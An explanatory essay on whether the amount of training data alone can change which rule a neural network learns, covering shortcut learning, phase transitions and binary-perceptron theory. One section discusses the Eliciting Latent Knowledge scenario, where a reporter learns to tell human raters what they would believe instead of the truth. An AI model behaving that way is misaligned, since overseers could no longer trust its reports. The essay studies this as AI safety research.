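# Can the amount of training data alone change which rule a model learns?

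## What does it mean for the amount of data to change the rule a model learns?

To train a neural network, a developer collects inputs paired with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until the network reproduces those answers. More than one rule fits any finite set of examples, so the network may learn a rule the developer didn't intend. Statisticians, physicists and AI safety researchers have all asked what determines which rule it learns. One possible answer is the amount of data. A network might learn one rule from ten thousand examples and a different rule from ten million examples of the same kind.

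*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons were always in the top left or bottom right. Shape and position therefore each determined the label, as did the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to use position.

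People sort these pictures by shape, so shape is the *intended rule*, the input-output rule the designers want the model to learn. Position is a *spurious rule*, one that agrees with the intended rule on most or all training examples but differs from it elsewhere. A *distinguishing example* is a training example on which the two rules give different answers, such as a star in the top left corner. The stars-and-moons training set has no distinguishing examples, so a network cannot determine from the data which rule the designers meant. The network's design can still affect which rule it learns. A convolutional network, for example, could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in an image.

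Real datasets are usually less tidy. Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, so the spurious rule "grass means cow" usually works, but it fails on the occasional photograph of a cow on a beach. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a medical classifier that can use the drains fitted to patients already under treatment as a sign of the disease, and then lose accuracy on the untreated patients it was meant for. Such datasets are usually called *underspecified*, meaning that several rules describe the data about equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) treats shortcuts in language models as a possible result of this ambiguity rather than a necessary result of the architecture.

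Suppose one cow photograph in 200 shows a beach. A thousand photographs then contain about five distinguishing examples, and a million contain about 5,000. The question is whether this larger count can change which rule a model learns, even though the share of such examples is the same.

### What "more data" can mean

People use "changing the amount of data" to mean at least three different things. First, a developer can draw more examples from the same source, which increases the *dataset size* (n) without changing the composition. Second, a developer can change the mixture, for instance by adding stars in the top left corner. This raises the share of distinguishing examples, so it would be unsurprising if the network learned a different rule. Geirhos and colleagues list changing the data to block a known shortcut as a separate remedy from collecting more. Third, a developer can increase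 the *task diversity*, which is the range of tasks that the examples come from.

Task diversity is easy to confuse with dataset size. A network similar to a language model might be trained on a million small prediction problems, where it sees a few points generated by a hidden formula and has to predict the next value. Those problems could come from ten formulas, each reused many times, or from a million different formulas. The dataset size is the same in both cases, but the network could succeed by memorizing the formulas only if there were ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, therefore treats task diversity as a separate axis in its account of such networks.

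This question concerns dataset size alone. That rules out much of the evidence that looks relevant, because many experiments vary something else. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), for example, trains a model on coloured shapes with prompts such as "red triangle", and masks the prompts to varying degrees to measure how ambiguity in the data affects learning. The masking changes the mixture of data.

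The effect of training time can also be mistaken for the effect of more data. If a network sees each example once, a larger dataset means more training steps, so we can't tell which of the two changed the rule unless the experiment separates them.

### Measuring the data and the rule

Ten thousand examples is a lot for a network with a hundred weights but very few for one with a billion. Theorists therefore use the *sample ratio* (α), the number of examples divided by the number of adjustable weights or input dimensions. In an example from *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997), 250 points are scattered in a space of 200 dimensions, and each is coloured black or white by coin toss. A single flat cut can almost certainly separate the colours, with a chance of failure of about 4 in 10²³. The counting formula behind that figure also shows that separating 250 points in ten dimensions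 is almost impossible. The sample ratio is 1.25 in the first case and 25 in the second. In the solvable models reviewed in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), theorists plot test error against this ratio and let the numbers of examples and weights grow together in fixed proportion.

We also need to measure which rule the network has learned. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures of stars and moons can't tell us, because shape and position predict the labels equally well there. A better test is to show the network stars in moon corners and moons in star corners, and record the share it labels by shape. That share is near 0 if the network uses position and near 1 if it uses shape. Physicists call this kind of quantity an *order parameter*, a single measured number that indicates which kind of solution the learner is in. Zhao adds that an order parameter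 is most convincing when it differs from the performance score being explained.

In the mathematical work, the order parameter is usually an *overlap*. It comes from a *teacher-student model*, in which a known network (the teacher) labels random inputs and another network (the student) learns from those labeled examples. The overlap measures how closely the student's weights point in the same direction as the teacher's. For the single-layer networks Kinzel discusses, a student with an overlap of 1 makes no errors, and one with an overlap of 0 does no better than chance.

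A toy case shows one way the number of training examples can change which rule a model learns. Take a network with 20 weights, each either on or off, so there are about a million possible settings. Suppose exactly one setting computes the intended rule, and 1,000 others each get a different random tenth of inputs wrong. The remaining settings make so many errors that a few examples rule them out. The learner picks at random among the settings that fit every example so far.

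Before any data arrive, the rough settings outnumber the exact one by a thousand to one. Each new example removes, on average, a tenth of the remaining rough settings and never removes the exact one. After 50 examples, about five rough settings remain, and the learner has roughly a one-in-five chance of picking the exact setting. After 66 examples, about one rough setting remains. After 80, the chance of picking the exact setting is about nine in ten. The learner's likely choice has changed from a rough setting to the exact one, even though all the examples came from the same source.

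The *free energy* of a group of solutions is a single score that adds their misfit to the data to a penalty for how few of them there are. The group with the lowest score is preferred. The penalty is logarithmic, so the exact solution, which has a thousand rivals, starts with a score 6.9 points higher than theirs. The rivals' misfit grows by about 0.105 points per example, so the scores meet at 66 examples. The number of examples at which the preferred solution changes is called the *critical dataset size*. The name "free energy" comes from physics, where energy and entropy (roughly, the number of available arrangements) trade off in the same way. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) treat a network's training loss as the energy and the volume of weight settings around a solution as the entropy.

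The toy learner is much simpler than a real one, which ordinarily trains step by step from a starting point instead of drawing at random from everything that fits the data. Huang and Deng caution that the randomness in such training need not lead to the balance between energy and entropy assumed in the physics. The count therefore shows that a switch is possible in principle, but not whether a trained network would make it.

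### Jump, threshold or slope

A change of rule can happen in different ways, and water shows all of them. When water is heated in an open pan, its density barely changes until 100 °C, where it turns to steam about 1,600 times less dense. This is a *first-order transition*, in which the order parameter (here density) jumps because a separate solution becomes the best one. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) describes this using free energy, which is lowest for the best solution. A second minimum appears, but it is higher than the first, so the best solution stays the same. As conditions change, the second minimum falls relative to the first until it is the lower of the two, and the best solution abruptly switches. The system itself may switch later, just as very clean water can pass 100 °C without boiling.

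If you heat water and steam together in a strong, sealed vessel, the liquid becomes less dense and the steam becomes denser, until their densities are equal at about 374 °C. When the vessel cools, the difference in density stays at zero down to that temperature, then gradually grows. Physicists call this a *continuous transition* because the order parameter, here the difference in density, starts to change at a definite threshold but doesn't jump.

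At pressures above about 218 atmospheres, heated water changes from a dense, liquid-like fluid to a thin, gas-like one without a boiling point, though its density may fall steeply over a few degrees. This is a *crossover*, a change that may be steep but has no threshold, even in an infinitely large system.

For a learner, the sample ratio takes the place of temperature, and the share of pictures labelled by shape could take the place of density. But an average over a whole network can hide jumps in its parts, as *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) explains with the same example. Compressed vapour condenses in droplets, so its average density can change gradually even though every patch is either liquid or gas. In a network, individual neurons correspond to the droplets, and some have learned a feature of the teacher while others have not.

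Strictly speaking, no finite system changes discontinuously. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) explains that a finite system's free energy comes from a finite sum of exponentials, each of which varies smoothly with temperature. A finite sum of smooth terms is itself smooth, so only an infinite sum can fail to be. Zhao applies this idea to learning, where a phase transition is a change that becomes sharp in an appropriate limit, "not merely a steep curve."

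In the toy count, the transition gets sharper when the network is ten times larger, with 200 weights and 10³⁰ rough settings. The scores now meet at about 656 examples, the same sample ratio as before (roughly 3.3). The chance of picking the exact solution still climbs from one in five to nine in ten over about 30 examples, between 640 and 670. But those 30 examples are now under 5% of the critical dataset size, compared with nearly half in the small network. When the chance is plotted against the sample ratio, the curve gets steeper with every increase in network size and becomes a vertical step only in the limit of infinite size.

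Size also makes individual cases behave like the average. *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems* notes that the energy of a system of N parts typically grows in proportion to N, while its fluctuations grow only as the square root of N. With a hundred parts, the fluctuations are around a tenth of the total, and with a million parts, around a thousandth. A pan of water has too many molecules for anyone to detect the rounding of its boiling point, but networks are much smaller. Kinzel shows a simulation in which a learner has to find the direction separating two clouds of points. The theory predicts a sharp corner where the overlap moves away from zero, but at 1,000 dimensions the corner in the simulation is still rounded. Specific tests are needed to tell a rounded jump from an ordinary steep slope.

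The distinction matters to anyone who extrapolates from small experiments, as AI developers often do. Lavie and colleagues describe the *scaling laws* that encourage this, in which test loss often falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the dataset grows. But loss is an average over inputs. If two rules agree on 999 inputs in 1,000, a switch between them may barely show in the curve, even though it changes what the model does on the remaining input, which may be the one the developers care about. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that most current methods for making models behave as intended work by shaping the training data, and that two networks can match on those data while computing their answers differently.

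More data might remove a shortcut seen in a pilot run, or it might lead a model that behaved well on a small dataset to learn a spurious rule. The kind of change determines how much warning developers get. In a crossover, the order parameter is probably already drifting in the pilot runs, and careful measurement could detect the drift. In a continuous transition, there is no such drift below the threshold, but the change beyond it starts small. With a first-order transition, a developer could train on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, find the same rule each time, and still have little idea which rule 400,000 examples would produce.

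## Which choices can more of the same data settle?

In the toy network with 20 weights, the intended rule was never wrong and its rivals sometimes were, so each new example could only help the intended rule. That may not hold for real training data, because the effect of more data depends on how often each rule is wrong on the distribution the examples come from.

If the spurious rule is wrong more often than the intended one, a large enough dataset almost always puts the intended rule ahead, because the spurious rule's extra errors grow in proportion to the number of examples, n, while chance shifts the count by only about the square root of n. In the cow photographs, for example, "grass means cow" fails on one in 200. A set of 100 cow photographs has a 61% chance of containing no beach, in which case the two rules tie. With 1,000 photographs, that chance falls below 1%.

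If the intended rule is wrong more often than the spurious rule, the same arithmetic shows that the spurious rule becomes more certain to fit better as the dataset grows. If the two rules agree on every input the source can produce, as shape and position do for the stars and moons, they fit equally well however large the dataset is. The choice between them then has to depend on something other than fit, such as their complexity.

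### A model with one shortcut

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) studies a model simple enough to solve exactly. (OOD means "out of distribution", or test data unlike the training data.) Each example has a label and two features, all of which are either +1 or −1. The invariant feature Z matches the label with probability (1 + γ)/2, and the shortcut S matches it with probability (1 + ρ)/2. When its strength, γ or ρ, is 0, a feature matches the label half the time, and when it is 1, the feature always matches. The two features' errors are independent. The intended rule is to answer Z, and the spurious rule is to answer S.

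Li's main example has γ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.80, so the intended rule is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. In 100 examples, the rules disagree on about 28. The shortcut is right on about 20 of those and the intended rule on about 8. A learner that picks the rule with fewer errors will pick the intended one only if an unusual sample cancels this lead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, says how unlikely that is. If Δ = ρ − γ is positive, the learner picks the shortcut with probability at least

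1 − exp(−nΔ²/8).

With Δ = 0.25, this guarantees a probability of at least 0.54 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 600. These guarantees are conservative. A normal approximation puts the actual probability at roughly 0.80 at n = 20 and 0.99 at n = 100. For a closer choice, with Δ = 0.025, the formula guarantees 0.99 only at n = 60,000.

The preferred rule never changes as n grows. The shortcut is already the more likely choice at 20 examples, and more data makes it nearly certain. A developer would have to move ρ below γ to reverse the choice, and that requires changing the composition of the data.

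Most learners can use both features at once. Li also analyses logistic regression, which computes the score w_Z·Z + w_S·S and answers with its sign. Training adds a *ridge penalty* to the loss, a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. When Z and S conflict, the feature with the larger weight determines the answer, so this learner also follows one rule or the other.

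Swapping the learner's two weights shows which rule it follows. On examples where the features agree, the swap doesn't change the score. Across all examples, it lowers the average loss by (ρ − γ)/2 × (w_Z − w_S). The swap also leaves the ridge penalty unchanged, so if ρ is greater than γ, it improves any setting that puts more weight on Z than on S. The best setting must then put more weight on S, the shortcut, and the switch comes exactly at ρ = γ. This proof assumes unlimited data, and the formula for finite n covers only the simpler learner that picks one of two fixed rules. Li simulated the full learner at 15 dataset sizes from 20 to 600, with 1,400 runs at each, and found the same pattern.

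A model that has learned the shortcut may still do well after training. If the shortcut's strength changes to ρ_test in use while γ stays the same, the shortcut's error rate exceeds the intended rule's by (γ − ρ_test)/2. At ρ_test = 0.70, the shortcut is wrong 15% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the intended rule. The shortcut does worse than the intended rule once ρ_test falls below 0.55, and worse than a coin toss once ρ_test is negative. At −0.30, it is wrong 65% of the time. The training data are the same in every case, so a developer can't learn which case to expect by collecting more of them.

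If the invariant feature is perfect (γ = 1) and the shortcut is not, the learner still gives the shortcut some weight, because a second feature that usually agrees makes its correct answers more confident. But the invariant feature always gets more weight, so the learner makes no errors even if the shortcut later reverses. If both features are perfect in training, Li's formulas give them equal weights, so the score is exactly zero whenever they conflict, however many examples the learner is trained on.

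### When more data makes test performance worse

A learner with many features can depend on unreliable ones to varying degrees. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) analyses ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and uses the same penalty on large weights. In *concept shift*, the relationship between inputs and answers changes after training, so the rule that best fits the training distribution is the wrong one for the test.

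In one version, all the features contribute to the answer during training, but only a fraction q of them still matter at test time. With no data, the learner predicts zero for everything. If the features contribute equally and independently, its test error is q, measured relative to the strength of the training signal. With unlimited data, it learns every training weight exactly, including those on features that no longer matter, so its error is 1 − q. As data accumulate, the error therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.3 if q is 0.7, but rises from 0.3 to 0.7 if q is 0.3.

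Let κ be the length of the test-time weight vector divided by the length of the training one, and let cos θ measure how closely their directions match, like the overlap in teacher-student models. The error is κ² without data and 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ² with unlimited data, so in general more data help only if κ cos θ is above 1/2. Nguyen and colleagues call this boundary between weak and strong shifts a phase transition, but there is no critical dataset size if all features vary equally and the penalty is set to the best value for the training distribution. The test error then either only rises or only falls as n grows.

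The result is different if some features vary more than others, because a learner needs fewer examples to learn the effects of high-variance features. Suppose the low-variance features become unreliable at test time. If the shift is strong enough, test error first falls as the learner picks up the reliable high-variance features, then rises as it picks up the others. A pilot run on a small dataset could therefore do well even though a much larger dataset of the same composition would give a worse model. If the high-variance features become unreliable instead, error can rise at first and fall later. In both cases, the error changes gradually.

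Nguyen and colleagues found similar effects in transformers, the type of network behind language models, which they trained to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. A longer list of examples made the answer worse when the final question followed a sufficiently different rule from the examples. They also trained classifiers on 10,000 to 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits or clothing, then scrambled the low-variance components of the test pictures. When few components were left intact, the classifiers trained on more pictures were less accurate. Every run made 2,000 passes through its dataset, so the largest dataset also had six times as many training steps as the smallest, and the image experiments can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training steps. The ridge calculation isolates the effect of data because it uses the exact best solution at each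 n.

### When a better fit is not enough

A model can learn a shortcut even when the intended rule fits the data better, because training may not find that rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual step-by-step method. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither value predicts the label by itself. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label except on a small share of distinguishing examples, and the remaining values are noise.

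An earlier theorem by Margalit Glasgow shows that, without the shortcut, a network can learn XOR from about d times a power of log d examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that a dataset of this order is not enough when the shortcut is present. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on those where it is wrong. The network has learned the spurious rule almost perfectly, even though the intended rule would make no errors.

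The model learns the shortcut instead of XOR because the weights on the shortcut grow sooner. The shortcut correlates with the label by itself, so its weights start growing at once, while the XOR weights can grow only from slight chance alignments in the network's random starting weights. Once the model uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, their loss is close to zero and they no longer move the weights toward XOR. The distinguishing examples still have a high loss, but they are too rare for the model to learn XOR from them before training ends.

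The theorem requires the share of distinguishing examples to shrink faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows. If the share stays constant, more training can eventually change the rule, because the distinguishing examples bring the shortcut's weights back down, which lets the XOR feature grow. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100-value inputs, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, after about 2.5 million examples. In their analysis of a simplified single neuron, the intended feature overtakes the shortcut in finite time for any constant share.

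Here the network switches from the spurious rule to the intended one without any change in the data's composition. But it uses each example only once, so more data also means more training steps, and the extra steps could be the cause. The theorem gives some reason to think the steps matter more. Under its conditions, networks with very small starting weights and very large batches fail to learn XOR, even though they process far more data in a similar number of steps. However, small starting weights also slow the learning of XOR, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

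In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found the same delay with a wider range of rules. With unlimited fresh examples, networks eventually learned the intended rule perfectly, even when only one example in 100 distinguished it from the shortcut. On limited datasets, the slower learning led to worse performance. Networks that had learned the intended rule also retained the shortcut in a largely separate group of neurons.

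A network that passes through a limited dataset many times can also use the shortcut for most examples and memorize the rest, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains. The shortcut plus a list of exceptions fits the training set as well as the intended rule does. But the list grows in proportion to the dataset, while the intended rule stays the same size. So if the learner has some tendency to avoid complexity, more data can favor the intended rule even when both solutions fit perfectly.

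A shortcut that usually agrees with the label may not always hinder a model from learning the intended rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), sufficiently large models were more likely to learn the intended rule when a shortcut agreed with the label on 90% of examples than when it agreed on 50%.

### The effect of penalties and large networks

A training penalty can also make a model use a spurious feature that adds nothing to the fit. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression where the answer depends only on a core feature, such as the boat in a picture. A spurious feature, such as blue water, tends to appear with it. They measure reliance on the water by pairing it with an unrelated object and checking whether the model's output still follows the original label. Without a penalty, and with at least as many examples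 as weights, the average reliance is zero. The core feature already explains everything predictable about the answer, so the water gets weight only by chance.

A ridge penalty changes this, because splitting weight between two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. For example, if each feature is a single number and the correlation between them is 0.8, the paper's formula gives the core feature a weight of about 0.81 and the spurious one about 0.14 at an effective penalty of 0.1. At 0.01, the weights are 0.97 and 0.02, and with no penalty they are 1 and 0.

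The effective penalty is slightly larger than the one the developer chose, and falls toward it as n grows. More data therefore reduces the reliance but can't remove it while the chosen penalty stays fixed. Lowering the penalty would remove it, but Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with plentiful data and standardized core features, the penalty with the best ordinary test score still leaves some reliance. That penalty usually falls as the dataset grows. In the equal-variance case that Nguyen and colleagues study, it is proportional to 1/n, so a developer who retunes the penalty whenever data is added should see the reliance gradually shrink.

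Very large networks can behave as if they had a penalty even when the developer adds none. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for random-features models, in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the last layer learns. If such a network has many more weights than examples, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a penalty proportional to d/n, where d is the number of input values in each feature and n is the number of examples. For a common type of neuron with d = 400 and n = 2,000, the penalty is about 0.05, enough to produce clear reliance on the spurious feature. Ten times the data would cut it to about 0.005, a level at which they find almost no such reliance, provided the network also grew to stay much larger than the dataset. The change is a gradual crossover because the penalty shrinks smoothly as n grows.

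### When human raters make mistakes

Developers often train AI systems on human judgements, and human mistakes can make a spurious rule fit better than the intended one. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and a second component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for people to judge, and hope it stays accurate when the AI's plans become too complicated to follow.

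The intended rule is to report what the AI's own model of the world implies about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that does this the direct translator. The spurious rule is to report what a person would believe after watching the video, and a reporter that does this is called the human simulator. The two give different answers if a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. In training, they give the same answer whenever the rater is right. When the rater is wrong, the human simulator makes the same mistake, so it matches the label and gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

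Suppose a misleading camera angle fools raters in one scenario in 1,000. The direct translator then disagrees with about ten labels in a dataset of 10,000 and about 1,000 in a dataset of a million. As in Li's model, adding more data of the same quality only strengthens the evidence for the spurious rule.

Raters' mistakes favour the human simulator only when they are predictable, and many are not. If a rater presses the wrong button at random, neither reporter can predict it, so it hurts both equally on average.

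Predictable mistakes may also be too rare to matter. If training already favours the direct translator for some other reason, a few contrary labels need not change the result. Christiano and colleagues note that how rare the mistakes must be depends on how many examples training needs. If it needs 10,000, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is safe, but if it needs a billion, the rate must be around one in a billion.

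Finally, modeling human mistakes may require a more complex rule. Suppose this extra complexity adds 500 points to the human simulator's free energy, where lower is better, and each mistake it copies subtracts five. It then needs 100 mistakes to offset the added complexity. At one mistake per 1,000 examples, the direct translator has the lower free energy up to 100,000 examples, and the human simulator does after that. The extra complexity therefore delays the switch to the *spurious* rule but doesn't prevent it once the dataset passes this critical size.

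Even that delay depends on the human simulator being the more complex of the two. Christiano and colleagues argue that it might be simpler, because the translation into human concepts may have to get longer as the AI's model of the world gets more detailed, while human reasoning stays the same size.

Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about reducing errors in the data. Developers could penalize only answers that raters confidently judge to be worse than an alternative, train another AI to point out possible mistakes, or recheck the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter. These methods change the labels or the scoring rather than the amount of data. Christiano and colleagues contrast their view with that of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers data errors a bigger obstacle. They see a deeper problem, which remains even if the raters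 never make a mistake. The direct translator and the human simulator then give identical answers on every training example, so adding more scenarios that people can judge correctly will never separate them.

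## Why does a network with binary weights jump to perfect generalization?

The toy network with 20 weights had only two kinds of setting that mattered: one exact setting, and a thousand that were each wrong on a tenth of inputs. Most networks also have settings with error rates in between, but physicists have shown that such a network can still jump to perfect generalization instead of improving gradually as data accumulate. They showed this for the *binary perceptron*, a simple network whose settings range from no errors to errors on every input. At a single sample ratio, the error rate of a typical setting that fits the training examples drops from about 26% to zero.

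### Students and teachers with binary weights

A perceptron multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total, +1 or −1. In the binary version every weight is also +1 or −1, so there are 2ᴺ possible networks. One of these, chosen at random, is the teacher. It labels αN random inputs, where α is the sample ratio. The learner picks a student at random from all the networks that match the teacher's labels on those inputs. The labels contain no mistakes, and the networks the learner can pick from include an exact copy of the teacher.

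The overlap between a student and the teacher is

R = 1 − 2k/N,

where k is the number of weights on which they differ. If N is 1,000 and 150 weights differ, R is 0.7.

The student's error rate depends only on R. Each network's weights form an arrow in the space of inputs, and the network divides that space with a flat boundary at right angles to its arrow. If the student's arrow makes an angle θ with the teacher's, their boundaries cross at the same angle, and the two networks disagree only on inputs that lie between the boundaries. Random inputs point in every direction equally often, so a share θ/π of them lie there. The arrows have the same length, which makes cos θ equal to R. The error rate is therefore

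arccos(R)/π,

as Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) explain in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes. A student with R = 0.7 has 85% of its weights right but still mislabels 25% of inputs.

### Counting the students that fit

How many students at a given overlap fit the whole training set? Before any data arrive, their number is the number of ways to choose which weights differ from the teacher's. For large N this is roughly exp(N·S(R)), where

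S(R) = −p ln p − q ln q

is the entropy per weight. Here p = (1 + R)/2 is the share of weights on which the student agrees with the teacher, and q = 1 − p is the share on which they differ. The entropy is highest at R = 0, where it equals ln 2, and it falls to zero at R = 1, where the only network is the teacher itself.

A student with overlap R labels one random example correctly with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π. The examples are independent, so it labels all αN correctly with that probability raised to the power αN. Multiplying by the number of students gives the average number that fit, exp(N·g), with

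g = S(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π).

The entropy is positive and doesn't depend on the data. The second term is negative and grows in proportion to α. While g is positive, the average number of fitting students at that overlap is exponentially large in N. Once g is negative, the number shrinks towards zero. Setting g to zero gives the sample ratio at which each kind of student runs out:

| Overlap R | Weights that differ | Error rate | Entropy S(R) | Sample ratio at which g = 0 |
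|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 0.562 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 25% | 0.423 | 1.448 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 14% | 0.199 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.031 | 0.68 |

Students with a negative overlap are no more numerous than those at R = 0 and make more errors, so the training data rules them out sooner. The last students it rules out are those near R = 0.7, at a sample ratio of about 1.448. Above that ratio, only the teacher's weights fit the data.

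Better students can run out before worse ones. Students at R = 0.99 make far fewer errors than those at R = 0.7, but there are so few of them that eliminating them all takes about half as much data.

Physicists call this calculation the *annealed approximation*. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues turned it into a strict guarantee in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. If the average number of wrong students that fit the data is far below one, nearly every dataset must leave none. More traditional bounds use a cruder measure of the number of possible rules, and would guarantee perfect learning here only after about N^1.5 examples. For N = 1,000 that is around 32,000 examples (ignoring constant factors), compared with 1,448. But Haussler and colleagues warn that a sudden drop in an upper limit on the error doesn't prove a sudden drop in the error itself.

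### From the average dataset to a typical one

The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because a typical dataset can leave no wrong students even when the average is far above one. For example, at α = 1.3 and N = 1,000, the formula gives an average of roughly 10²⁰ wrong students that fit the data, but a typical dataset leaves none.

Suppose, for example, that we start with a billion students and each training example keeps either 90% or 10% of them, with equal chance. The average example keeps half, so after 20 examples the average number left is about 950. But a typical run has ten examples of each kind, which leaves 0.035 students, or most likely none. The average is so much higher because a few lucky runs leave millions.

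Something similar happens in the perceptron. Two students with similar weights give the same answer to most inputs, so they tend to fit or fail a dataset together. Datasets also vary in how many wrong students they rule out, because most fairly good students correctly classify inputs far from the teacher's boundary. A few unusual datasets therefore leave a huge number of wrong students, and these datasets dominate the average.

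To find the typical number, physicists average its logarithm instead. The number of students that fit the data behaves like a product of many random factors, so its logarithm behaves like a sum of many random terms, which stays close to its average. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (Mézard, 2023) describes the same problem in spin glasses, the magnetic materials with randomly interacting atoms for which physicists developed the method. Two samples of the same alloy differ in their microscopic details, but almost all large samples respond to a magnetic field in nearly the same way. In learning, the randomness comes from the training set.

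Averaging a logarithm directly is hard. The *replica method* replaces it with something easier, using the fact that ln Z is the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n shrinks to zero. If Z is 100, for instance, the expression gives 4.71 at n = 0.01 and 4.62 at n = 0.001, while ln 100 is 4.605. Here Z is the number of students that fit, and Lucibello and Malatesta divide the calculation into four steps:

1. Treat n as a whole number. Zⁿ then counts groups of n students, called replicas, that all fit the same dataset. Average this count over all possible datasets.
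2. The individual examples drop out of the average. What remains depends on the overlap of each replica with the teacher and on the overlaps between pairs of replicas.
3. When N is large, one combination of overlaps contributes so much more than the rest that the others hardly matter. Find that combination.
4. Guess a pattern for the overlaps, the simplest being that all replicas are alike, and let n shrink to zero in the resulting formula.

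The last step takes a formula worked out for whole numbers and extends it to fractions, which is why Haussler and colleagues avoided the method in their own proofs.

The teacher was drawn at random from the same 2ᴺ networks as the students, so given the data, it is statistically indistinguishable from any other network that fits. Two fitting students picked at random therefore overlap with each other as much as each overlaps with the teacher, and a single number, R, describes both kinds of overlap.

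The result is a curve showing the typical entropy of fitting students at each overlap, and it has two peaks. The peak at R = 1 always has a height of zero, because it contains one network and ln 1 is zero. The other peak is at a lower overlap and falls as the amount of data grows. While this second peak is above zero, exponentially many poor students fit the data, and a fitting student picked at random will almost certainly be one of them. The peak reaches zero at a sample ratio of about 1.245. The equations in the lecture notes place it at R ≈ 0.69 at that point, so the error rate drops from about 26% to zero in a first-order transition.

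For N = 1,000, the threshold is 1,245 examples. No method could identify the teacher's 1,000 binary weights from fewer than 1,000 examples, because each label gives at most one bit of information.

### Why there is no gradual path

A student can't approach the teacher gradually, because the networks closest to the teacher are among the first that the data rule out. With 1,000 weights, the nearest students differ from the teacher in one weight. Their overlap with the teacher is 0.998, but they still mislabel 2% of inputs. There are 1,000 such students, and each fits 500 examples with a probability of about 0.00004. So with 500 examples, or half an example per weight, the expected number of these students that fit is already only 0.04.

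The table shows the general pattern. Between R = 0.9 and R = 0.99, the share of wrong weights falls by a factor of ten but the error rate only by a factor of about three, because close to the teacher the error is proportional to the square root of that share. The entropy falls by a factor of more than six. Near the teacher, then, the number of students shrinks faster than their errors do, and the data clear out the whole neighbourhood early. When the crowd near R = 0.7 finally disappears, nothing is left between it and the teacher. (If the weights can take any value, a student can always move a little closer, and the usual result is gradual improvement.)

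Whether there is a gap can also depend on the intended rule. Haussler and colleagues analyse rules that work like checklists. Each input has N features, each on or off at random, and a rule outputs yes if every feature in its list is on. Suppose the intended rule has an empty list, so it always outputs yes. A list with one feature is wrong half the time, and longer lists are wrong more often, so no rule has an error rate between 0 and 50%. Each example rules out every list containing a feature that was off, which eliminates about half of the remaining features. After about log₂ N examples, or ten if N is 1,000, none remain. In the limit of large N, the error of the worst rule that still fits the examples drops from nearly 100% to zero at that point.

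If the intended rule instead always answers no, a list of i features is wrong only when all i are on, which happens once in 2ⁱ inputs. The possible rules then include ones with error rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the calculated error falls gradually, with no jump. The inputs and the set of possible rules are the same in both cases.

### From calculation to proof

Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida published their derivation of the limit of 1.448 in 1989. Géza Györgyi found the jump using statistical physics in 1990, as did Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990) in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, which combined calculations with numerical studies. They also reported that, for datasets of intermediate size, perfect generalization coexists with a second, metastable state.

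*Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) also applies these methods to noisy training, in which each mistake makes a student less likely but never rules it out. Kinzel describes the result for very noisy training, where each mistake multiplies a student's probability by exp(−β) and β is small. Only the product βα then matters, where α is the number of examples per weight. The teacher becomes the best solution when βα reaches 1.69, but the poor solution persists as a metastable one until 2.08. At β = 0.1, where each mistake makes a student about 10% less likely, these values are about 17 and 21 examples per weight. The jump therefore needs much more data when training is noisy, but it remains abrupt.

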